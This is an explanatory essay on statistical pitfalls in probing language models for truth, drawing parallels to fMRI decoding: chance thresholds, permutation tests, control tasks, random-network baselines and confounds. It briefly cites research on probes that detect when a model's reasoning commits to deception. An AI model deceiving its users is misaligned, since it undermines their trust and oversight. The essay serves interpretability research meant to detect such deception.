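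The best-known argument for multiple-comparisons correction is a scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal while the photographs were on screen with its signal during rest.

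At a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, Bennett and colleagues found a cluster of active voxels inside the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. A typical fMRI volume has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 by chance. Many researchers still relied on such thresholds. In five journals' fMRI papers from 2008, Bennett and colleagues found that the share using a proper correction ranged from 60% to about 75%. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about correction in fMRI.

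*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the dead salmon experiment for language models. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a well-known language model, with random weights. At each layer, it correlates the main directions of variation in the activations with whether the review is positive. Some of these correlations have p < 0.05 before correction for the number of tests. Correction would remove them, but the paper also describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the effect in a randomised network. Shuffling the labels can't expose these cases, because the signal in the random network is real, so researchers have to probe a randomised network to detect them.

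### How far above 50% counts

For a fixed probe and independent test items, there is no need to shuffle at all. With two balanced classes, the probability of getting at least $z$ of $n$ items right by guessing is

$$P(\text{at least } z \text{ correct}) = \sum_{i=z}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

The smallest $z$ that brings this below 5% depends heavily on $n$.

| Test items | Correct answers needed | Accuracy |
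|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% |

Neuroscientists mostly work near the top of this table. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 datasets of random numbers, divided each into two arbitrary classes and ran ordinary cross-validated decoders on them. With fewer than 100 examples, accuracy was sometimes as high as 70%. Neither switching between three kinds of classifier nor repeating the cross-validation 20 times made much difference, and leaving out one example at a time made the scores more variable. They found the same spread in real brain activity. In one test, they used decoders to predict an event from activity recorded before it happened, using electrodes implanted in four epilepsy patients. They criticize many published studies for only comparing their accuracy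 with 50%.

Cross-validation complicates the binomial formula because the folds share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent. A lecture from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) therefore recommends a permutation test when cross-validation is used and the binomial test when it is not. The two tests gave similar thresholds on Combrisson and Jerbi's random numbers, though the permutation test was slightly stricter in small samples.

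People who probe language models can usually collect enough test statements to match the largest sample sizes in the table. With 10,000 statements, a probe that is right 51% of the time has a p-value of about 0.02 but is useless as a lie detector. Since even such a weak probe reaches significance at that sample size, the useful number is the accuracy or AUROC, with a confidence interval.

Brain imagers have been moving the same way. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 42 authors, argues that a response of exactly zero is unlikely anywhere in the brain's grey matter, so whether a region passes a threshold depends largely on how much data the researchers collected. The paper recommends that brain maps also show weaker results, faded but visible. For a truth probe, the equivalent is to plot the AUROC at every layer, including those where it is poor.

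### Some participants or most of them

Decoding studies usually fit a separate decoder for each volunteer and then use a t-test to check whether the average accuracy is above 50%. Allefeld and colleagues show that a significant result does not support the conclusion researchers have drawn from it, that the effect is typical of people in general.

For ordinary brain activation, an average above zero across people suggests a tendency in the population. A picture may raise activity in one person and lower it in another, so the average can be zero even though individuals differ. An average accuracy above 50% does not support the same inference. A decoder's measured accuracy can fall below 50% by bad luck, but its true accuracy cannot, because a brain region cannot carry less than zero information about the labels. Since nobody has a true accuracy below 50% to offset the people in whom decoding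 works, the true average is above 50% if decoding works in anyone.

Suppose a decoder scores 70% in three of twelve volunteers and exactly 50%, or chance, in the other nine. The average accuracy is 55%, and a one-sided t-test against chance gives p = 0.04, even though most of the volunteers show no effect. In simulations, Allefeld and colleagues found that the t-test on accuracies became significant more easily as the effect grew less consistent from person to person. A t-test on ordinary activation becomes significant less easily as the effect grows less consistent.

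They propose estimating the prevalence of the effect, meaning the proportion of people who have it. Take the lowest accuracy among the $N$ volunteers, call it $m$, and let $p(m)$ be the probability that a person without the effect scores at least $m$ by luck. A person with the effect scores at least $m$ with some unknown probability, which cannot exceed 1. If a proportion $\gamma$ of the population has the effect, then

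$$P(\text{all } N \text{ score at least } m) \le \big[(1-\gamma)\,p(m) + \gamma\big]^N.$$

When the right-hand side is below 0.05, that value of $\gamma$ is too small to explain the data. Solving for the value at which it equals $\alpha = 0.05$ gives a lower bound on the prevalence:

$$\gamma_0 = \frac{\alpha^{1/N} - p(m)}{1 - p(m)}.$$

Allefeld and colleagues tried this on scans of twelve people looking at objects from four categories. Each person's data allowed only 16 relabellings, but these combine across people in about 280 trillion ways, of which the researchers sampled 10 million. After correcting for the number of voxels, they could conclude that about 27% of voxels carry information about the category in at least some people. In roughly half of those voxels, the lower bound on the share of the population with the effect reached 0.70, the highest value the method allowed with this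 many people and shuffles. They suggest calling an effect typical when more than half the population has it.

Truth-probe papers also report averages over models, topics or layers, which can be misread in the same way. A mean AUROC of 0.75 over four topics could be 0.75 on each, or 1.0 on two and 0.5 on the other two. Papers that make claims about particular models or topics can avoid this problem, since they usually have enough data to test each one separately and report all the results. Layers are not a sample from a population either, and the interesting question is which of them carry the signal.

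A claim about language models in general requires an inference from a sample. Researchers choose models they can download, so the sample is not random. Even if it were, finding the signal in all four models tested would put the 95% lower bound on the proportion of models that carry it at $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47%. Showing that most models carry the signal would take at least five models.

The argument that scores can't cancel out when averaged applies only when training and test data come from the same task. Allefeld and colleagues note that a decoder trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another can have a true accuracy below chance. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements and nearly perfect scores on plain statements. The average is about 0.5, the same as for probes that had found nothing.

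### A probe that reads one word

Suppose someone writes 200 true and 200 false statements and, without noticing the imbalance, uses the word "officially" in 180 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. A researcher trains a probe on half of each set and tests it on the rest. The model's activations reflect whether the word has occurred, and the probe learns to classify statements containing it as true. It correctly classifies 90 of the 100 true test statements and 90 of the 100 false ones, so its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.90.

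Next the researcher shuffles all 400 labels and reruns everything. The word now occurs about equally often under both labels, and the shuffled probes average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The real score is more than 11 standard deviations above that average, so none of the 999 shuffles comes near it, which gives p = 0.001.

The test correctly detects that the labels and the activations are related, through the word. But shuffling the labels breaks their link to the word as well as their link to truth, so the drop to 50% cannot show which link the probe depended on. Running 9,999 shuffles would lower p to 0.0001 even though the probe detects nothing about truth.

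A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on the word can restrict the shuffling, exchanging labels only among the statements that contain the word and, separately, among those that do not. Every shuffled dataset still has 180 "true" labels among the 200 statements with the word, so a probe that uses only the word scores about 90% on these datasets too, and p is large. If a probe is clearly more accurate on the real labels than on the restricted shuffles, it must be using something besides the word. However, this test only works for properties the researcher has thought of, and with just 20 exceptions in each group it has little power.

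The example also shows why the shuffle should include the test labels. Suppose the researcher shuffles only the training labels, and the probe can use only the word. It will learn, at random, to treat the word as a sign of truth or of falsehood, and will score about 90% or about 10% on the real test labels. These scores still average 50%, so a researcher who checks only the average would miss that about half of the shuffled probes score as well as the real one.

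A probe described by Dingeto had a similar flaw. It scored 0.985 by detecting the answer the model was about to give, but fell to chance on a test that separated the model's output from its belief. It would have easily passed an ordinary permutation test.

### Shuffled labels in a medical study

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used shuffled labels to support a claim about what their probe detects. They took 500 questions from a medical exam and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet post. One question about heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical-note version.

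Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then read each question and answer, followed by a request to say whether the answer was medically correct. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the end of that request. Mishra and colleagues fitted them on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

As a check, they shuffled the training labels and refitted the probes. The AUROC fell from 0.71–0.77 to a mean of 0.488, and they concluded that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure in the activations.

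The comparison flatters the probe somewhat, because the 0.488 is an average over all layers, while the main results use the best layer for each model and style. Their paper also gives the best-layer scores for shuffled labels, which make a fairer match. These are averages over the four models:

| Style | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 |
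| Internet post | 0.696 | 0.558 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 |

Choosing the best layer is enough to explain shuffled scores above 0.5. With $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong answers in the test set, an AUROC with no signal behind it has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^+ + n^- + 1}{12\, n^+ n^-}},$$

which is 0.041 for 100 of each. Mishra and colleagues probed every second layer, or about 15 per model, and the best of 15 independent layers would average about 0.57.

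For textbook prose, 0.775 is far above what chance would produce. The result for clinical notes is less clear. The highest score for any single model and style with shuffled labels was 0.622, and two of the four models scored lower than that on clinical notes with the real labels (0.608 and 0.614). A full set of shuffles, with the best layer's score recorded each time, would show whether those two scores are above chance.

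But even an overwhelming result would not show that the probe detects correctness. Mishra and colleagues found that answer length behaves like the word "officially". Claude tended to make the correct answers somewhat longer than the wrong ones, and a classifier that only counts words gets an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten questions. That classifier's AUROC would also fall to about 0.5 if the labels were shuffled.

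The paper has better evidence elsewhere. In the exam's original answer options, length barely predicts which answer is correct (the word counter scores 0.52). Probes fitted and tested on those options averaged 0.653 across the four models, ranging from 0.611 to 0.705, so the activations contain information about the correct answer besides its length. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is not a length artefact, which is fair for the signal that remains with the original options. That remainder is a little over half of the textbook probe's margin above chance, though the original options differ from the rewritten ones in other ways that could also have lowered the score. The exam's wrong answers might still differ from the right ones in ways other than length, such as how natural they sound.

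They also ran a test in which length could not help, using 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. For each question, Claude took a correct claim from a clinician's reply and changed as little as possible to make it false. The word counter scored 0.51 on this test. The textbook probes, without refitting, scored 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller ones.

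The paper's main finding about style is that a probe fitted on textbook prose loses about 0.10 AUROC on average on the other three styles. That figure depends on using the test questions to choose the best layer for each style. Someone deploying the probe would have to choose the layer on textbook questions alone, which raises the average loss to 0.16. Some of the difference between styles could come from how much longer Claude made the correct answers in each, although Mishra and colleagues say that answer length does not affect such comparisons because the same procedure produced the inputs in every style. The word counter's score varies by up to 0.17 across the rewritten questions.

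## Control tasks and untrained networks as baselines

A probe that passes a permutation test has found a real relation between activations and labels, but that relation may have little to do with the model's training. A probe with high capacity, meaning it can fit complicated rules, may have learned to compute the labels itself. The wording of the statements may also predict the labels, so that a probe could succeed on almost any encoding of the text. Researchers check for these possibilities by comparing the probe with baselines that lack some of what the model learned.

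| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The activations, the probe and the identity of each word | Any meaning in the labels |
| Word counts | The text and the labels | Everything the model knows or computes |
| Static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) | Learned facts about separate words | Everything that depends on context |
| Randomly initialised network | The text and the architecture | Everything learned in training |
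| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Alignment with single neurons |
| Early checkpoint | The architecture and whatever the network learns first | Later learning |

### Every layer contains the answer

The data processing inequality, the theorem behind "decoding from the retina", shows why a high score needs a baseline. Let $S$ be a statement, $T$ its label, and $H_1, H_2, \dots$ the activations of successive layers at all token positions. The mutual information $I(T;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. In this notation, the inequality is

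$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;H_1) \ge I(T;H_2) \ge \dots$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) go further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and argue that these are really equalities. As long as no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the network has lost no information.

In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, the sentence determines the label, so $I(T;S)$ is exactly one bit. Every layer of the model then carries one bit about truth, as does the text file the statements came from. A network with random weights also carries this bit, as long as it too keeps the sentences distinct.

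Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe learning a task is no different from the activations encoding it, and that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can. They acknowledge that many researchers instead want to know how easy the information is to extract, and leave it to others to define that. For truth probes, ease of extraction is the interesting part. A linear probe can't learn the world's geography from a thousand labelled sentences, so if it correctly classifies statements about new cities, most of the processing that separates true statements from false ones must have happened before the probe. A baseline tests whether the probe could have reached the same accuracy without that processing.

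### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by memorising. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence.

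Even a very powerful probe scores at chance on held-out data with ordinary shuffled labels, because those labels follow no pattern that carries over. A probe can learn control labels, but only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
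| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate at memorising random labels. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the network did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not improve selectivity.

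Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, because the best solution to a control task is a lookup table. They argue that memorising is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results show that it also depends on the activations. With the same linear probe, control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, probably because words are easier to identify from the first.

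Control tasks don't apply directly to truth probes, because the label belongs to a whole statement and most statements occur only once. But names recur, so a researcher could toss a coin for each city and give every statement about that city the same label. If the test statements mention cities from the training set, the control score measures how much the probe gains by memorising names. If no city appears in both sets, any probe will score at chance on the control task, because the names it memorised don't appear in the test statements.

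A control task can group examples by any property, not just by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

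*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses random labels less convincingly. It predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from activations partway through its reasoning. A linear probe gets 32% right, and a more powerful attention probe gets 88%. To check that the attention probe isn't solving the questions itself, the paper trains an identical probe on random labels, and it scores 28%. But unless the random labels follow some pattern, no probe can predict them on new questions, even one that could solve the real questions from the text. Training the attention probe on the input embeddings of the same tokens would be a better check.

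### Counting the bits

Accuracy shows how well a probe ends up doing but not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob. She sends a first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_M$, the total length in bits is

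$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} \;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

The labels for 1,000 statements, half of them true, take 1,000 bits to send uncompressed. If a probe performs at chance for the first 50 examples, then reaches 95% accuracy, with confidence to match, and stays there, each later label takes about 0.286 bits. The total is about $50 + 950 \times 0.286$, or 322 bits. If a probe on another model's activations performs at chance for the first 500 examples instead, the total is 643 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

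On ELMo's lowest layer, which encodes words without their context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%). But encoding the control labels took 267,000 bits, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. These bit counts come from a second method, which directly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights, and the block-by-block method gave similar results. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and depths of probe on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real task for all ten.

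This makes "easy to extract" measurable, but it doesn't identify what the probe has extracted. If the word "officially" appeared in most of the true statements, a probe would learn that rule from a few examples and the code would be very short.

### What the text gives away

Parts of speech are a poor way to demonstrate the value of probing, because the word itself is usually enough to predict them. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations yielded more information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%.

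In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ran this kind of test on Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. The baseline, which Garg calls a floor, is the best of several classifiers trained on short runs of letters and words from the statements, without any language model.

| Statements about | Accuracy from wording alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) |
| The same, with "not" | 0.45 (0.39–0.50) |
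| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 (0.52–0.76) |
| Miscellaneous common claims | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) |
| One number being larger than another | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) |
| One number being smaller than another | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) |

A probe can learn to judge number comparisons from its training data alone, since a sentence that begins "ninety is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on these statements can therefore barely beat the baseline, however good the model is. City statements are the opposite case, because the training data contains no clue to where an unseen city lies.

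Garg suggests reporting how much of the available room above the floor a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For truth, the ceiling is 1. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on translations, with an accuracy of 0.97. The wording classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 0.49, so $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49)$, or 0.94. That is good evidence that the probe used something the model had learned. The floor, which is the wording classifier's score, can also help explain why a probe fails. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" gets every statement wrong, because its rule is backwards there. Marks and Tegmark's probe on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.07 on the same test, which suggests that it had learned much the same rule. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter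 version scored 0.55.

The same comparison works for brain recordings. In an experiment where something bumps an arm, Garg predicts the resulting force from the activity of neurons in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. The baseline predicts the force from the arm's position and movement before the bump. It explains only about 10% of the variation in force, so the neural decoder's score needs little correction.

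In other truthfulness datasets, surface features predict the labels better. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses six crude features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, to classify answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. Together they reach an AUROC of 0.715, which falls to 0.641 without the number of negations, the most useful feature. An AUROC of 0.75 on TruthfulQA is therefore very little evidence that a probe detects truth. By contrast, *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the moment when a model's reasoning commits to a deception, finds that word-count classifiers stay near chance while probes on the activations do better.

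*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes the comparison in its standard score, which is the number of percentage points by which a probe beats the strongest text baseline. This is good practice, but the paper uses the probe's peak score. If the researcher selects the peak layer using the test data, the score overstates the probe's advantage.

A classifier that learns only from the probe's training statements is a weak baseline, though, because it has no access to the wider text in which "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Static word embeddings, trained on huge amounts of text, partly encode such associations, so a baseline built from them would be harder to beat on the city statements.

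### Untrained networks

A few lines of code can randomize a language model's weights to test whether a probe still works, which nobody can do with the connections in a living brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds correlations in a BERT with random weights and also trains a probe on the same activations. The probe predicts whether a film review is positive with cross-validated accuracy clearly above chance.

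There is nothing mysterious about this. An untrained network still gives each word in its vocabulary its own random vector, $e(x)$, and the paper averages activations over each text. If the random layers do little to disturb these vectors, the probe's score for a text of $n$ words is roughly

$$w \cdot \bar h \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w \cdot e(x_k),$$

which amounts to giving each word a score and averaging. Training the probe can push the score of "awful" down and that of "wonderful" up, and the network has no need to understand either.

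The paper separates two errors here. The uncorrected correlations are estimation errors, caused by noise and many tests. The second error is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what they want to claim. The probe's accuracy means that sentiment is linearly decodable from the random network, and collecting more reviews would only make that more certain, but decodability doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

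To deal with this, the paper replaces the shuffled labels of a permutation test with 100 random networks. It trains a probe on each one and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the trained network. It tries this on three tasks:

- Sentiment, with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beats guessing by a wide margin, but none is significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers come closer.
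- Parts of speech, with 500 sentences. Only the middle layers remain significant, and the effects shrink substantially.
- The coordinates of places around the world, using the small model Pythia-160m. Here the paper keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and after passing through random layers they still explain about 38%. The trained model's final layers do significantly better than this.

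The sentiment test measures whether training made sentiment easier to decode linearly from averaged activations. Individual words already reveal so much about sentiment that there is little left to gain, so the result doesn't mean that BERT learned nothing about it. The paper suggests that a label that can't be linearly decoded from the words would make a useful contrast. Truth in the city statements looks like such a label, given Garg's floor of 0.46.

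Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on truth probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, took activations from its twelfth layer for statements about classes of animals, and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the activations. The probes' AUROCs on the remaining 30% were 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50. All four were 1.0 when the model had its trained weights.

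Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction comes from pretraining, not from the probes. For this dataset and layer, the gap between the trained and random networks is far too large for the probes alone to explain. But the random network is a weak baseline. They read only the last token, where an untrained network may mix the words of the sentence in a way that a simple probe can't undo, so a classifier trained on word counts might well do better. Beating the random network also shows only that pretraining supplied something useful. Familiarity with the sentence would explain the result as well as truth would, since a network learns both in training.

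### Why rotating the activations changes nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends cheaper nulls, including a random rotation of the residual stream, and notes that different nulls answer different questions. For an ordinary linear probe, this one answers none. Let $Q$ be a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the space, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Replace each activation $h_i$ with $Qh_i$ and each candidate weight vector $w$ with $Qw$. Then

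$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh_i) = w^\top Q^\top Q\, h_i = w \cdot h_i, \qquad \|Qw\|^2 = w^\top Q^\top Q\, w = \|w\|^2.$$

Rotating the activations and a probe's weights together changes neither the probe's scores nor the usual L2 penalty on large weights, which is proportional to $\|w\|^2$. Every probe for the original activations therefore has a rotated version with the same training loss on the rotated activations. The rotated version of the best probe is the best probe for the rotated activations, and it makes the same predictions on test data. In a test with $B$ rotations, all $B$ scores equal the real score (up to rounding), which gives $p = (1+B)/(1+B) = 1$ however well the model encodes truth. A difference-of-means probe also makes the same predictions after rotation, because its weights rotate with the activations.

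The rotation destroys any special role for single entries of the activation. It would be a sensible null for the claim that one particular neuron tracks truth, or for a probe with a penalty that favours using few entries, but it cannot test whether truth is linearly decodable.

### A baseline for truth

The ideal baseline for a truth probe would be a network that has learned everything the model has about words, grammar and style but has no linear signal for truth. An early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, may come close. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) trained a tiny transformer on sequences of two facts that were either both correct or both random. The transformer first memorised which attribute went with which subject, and true and false sequences became linearly separable only much later.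 If large models learn in the same order, a checkpoint saved between the two phases would have memorised the facts without having a truth direction.

Such checkpoints are available for open models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probes a one-billion-parameter OLMo model at 37 points in early training, starting from random weights, and compares the probes with a classifier given only individual words. A truth-probe study could use this design almost unchanged.

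A fair comparison would have to treat every baseline exactly like the real probe, with the same split into training and test statements and the same search over layers. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since a probe that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. The comparison would report the gap between the probe and the strongest baseline, with a confidence interval from repeatedly resampling the test statements and recomputing both scores. Garg's floors and Bao and colleagues' random network each supply part of this, but for different statements, because Garg did not compute a floor for the animal dataset.

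## Confounds: whether the probe reads truth or something that goes with it

A probe can outperform word-count and random-network baselines and still detect something other than truth, such as how familiar a sentence is. A property that varies with the truth label and could explain the probe's success is called a confound. The fourth of the six claims that make up "the model represents truth" is that the probe detects truth rather than a confound. Neuroscientists have found the equivalent claim hard to establish even for a property as simple as the tilt of a grating.

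### What orientation decoders pick up in V1

V1 contains neurons tuned to tilt, but researchers disagree about what an fMRI decoder uses to detect it. If Kamitani and Tong were right that the decoder uses each voxel's uneven mix of columns, decoding could reveal structure much finer than a voxel. This hope encouraged many researchers to try decoding elsewhere in the brain.

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, proposed a coarser source of the orientation signal. They showed three people a ring-shaped grating whose tilt stepped through 16 angles. In separate sessions, they used rotating wedges to map which direction from the centre of gaze each voxel covered. Voxels tended to respond slightly more to stripes that pointed towards the centre of gaze. For example, voxels covering spots straight above the centre responded more to vertical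 stripes, and those covering spots to the side responded more to horizontal ones. The preferred angle changed smoothly across V1, over distances far larger than a column.

To test whether the decoder depended on this map, Freeman and colleagues removed from each voxel's signal the part that its place in the visual field predicted. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, where guessing among 16 tilts would give about 6%. Removing a similar component at random left accuracy at 43%. The remaining 20% was no more than they expected from small errors in matching maps recorded on different days. They also averaged all the voxels that covered similar directions, which should blur out differences in their mix of columns. They could still decode tilt well above chance from very few of these averages.

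In 2014 the neuroscientist Thomas Carlson suggested that the map itself might come from the pictures. Where a grating's stripes meet its edge, the image contains tilts and stripe widths other than the intended ones. The mixture depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge.

Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, tested this idea, although two of them had worked on the 2011 paper. They simulated V1 with voxels that added up the responses of neurons of every preferred tilt equally, so that no voxel could favour a tilt because of its mix of neurons. When they fed the 2011 gratings into the simulation, the voxels still preferred stripes that pointed towards the centre.

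They then scanned people looking at gratings overlaid with a contrast pattern that cut the stripes into either concentric rings or wedges. The simulation predicted that switching patterns would turn the voxels' preferred tilts by 90 degrees, and it did. Decoders trained and tested on the same pattern were accurate, but decoders trained on one pattern and tested on the other were below chance. When the researchers shifted one pattern's labels by 90 degrees, decoding across patterns became almost as accurate as decoding within one. The decoders had mostly been detecting how the stripes met the edges. Testing on held-out gratings with the same edges could not have revealed this, because the edge effect changes with the tilt.

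Edges are probably only part of the explanation. The reviewers of *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* pointed to work by Carlson's own group that allowed for other contributions. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* argues that fMRI picks up fine-grained patterns. It uses pairs of spirals whose stripes tilt away from the line to the centre by the same angle in opposite directions, so a preference for stripes that point towards the centre favours neither spiral.

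In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) used scans of eight people who each viewed at least 9,000 photographs. For each voxel, they compared a model that could reproduce only edge effects with one that also allowed a preference for certain tilts. The two models predicted new responses about equally well across all voxels, but the model with tilt preferences did better in the voxels with the clearest signals. The preferred tilts again formed a roughly radial map.

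So V1 has a coarse map of tilt, but many decoders probably got much of their accuracy from the edges of the pictures. Similarly, a language model could represent truth while a particular probe succeeds for some other reason.

### Confounds that averaging would cancel

*Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that decoders can pick up some confounds that older methods of analysing brain images remove. Suppose volunteers follow one of two rules, and a brain region responds to how hard they are working but not to the rules. Half find rule A harder and half find rule B harder. The older method averages the difference in activity between the rules across volunteers, so the differences from the two halves cancel. But a decoder fitted to each person separately can use difficulty to tell the rules apart. Its accuracy can then be above 50% in both halves,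 so averaging accuracy across volunteers doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode trace the problem to "directionless" statistics, which measure how well two conditions can be told apart but not which produced more activity. Todd and colleagues object only to the conclusion that the region represents the rule. Discover quotes them as having no complaint about the claim that a region's activity can predict behaviour.

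The same thing could happen with truth probes. Imagine a dataset with ten topics, in which the true statements are two words longer than the false ones in five topics and two words shorter in the other five. True and false statements have the same average length over the whole dataset, so a researcher who checks only that average will find nothing wrong. But probes fitted to each topic separately could use length in all ten. The check has to match how the probes are fitted, which here means comparing lengths within each topic.

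### Remedies and how they can fail

Balancing a design so that the confound occurs equally often under each label is the obvious remedy, but it can make things worse. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The brain signal depends only on the order of the trials, and is always 10 on the first trial and 20 on the second. To balance the order, A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. Each condition then has the values 10, 10, 20 and 20, and a t-test correctly finds no difference.

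If run 1 is left out, the remaining values for A are 10, 20 and 20 (mean 16.7) and those for B are 20, 10 and 10 (mean 13.3), so a decoder trained on them classifies high values as A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so the decoder gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%. Holding out a run unbalanced a design that was balanced as a whole. A truth probe can fail in the same way if a random split separates matched pairs of true and false statements, as with the near-identical pairs that gave an accuracy of 0.244.

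A researcher puzzled by the 0% might use a t-test to check whether reaction times differed between the conditions. If reaction times also depend only on trial order, the test will again find no difference, and the researcher will wrongly rule out the confound. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on the control data as on the brain data. The cross-validated decoder gets 0% on the reaction times too, which exposes the problem. They suggest doing the same with design variables, such as trial order, and with simulated data that contain no effect.

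*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* takes this approach with two confounds, sex and the place where each teenager joined the study. Besides predicting drinking from brain scans, it predicts each confound from the scans, and drinking from each confound. For a truth probe with sentence length as the confound, this would mean predicting length from the activations and truth from length. Mishra and colleagues' word counter made the second of these predictions. Length can mislead the probe only if the activations encode it and it helps predict the label.

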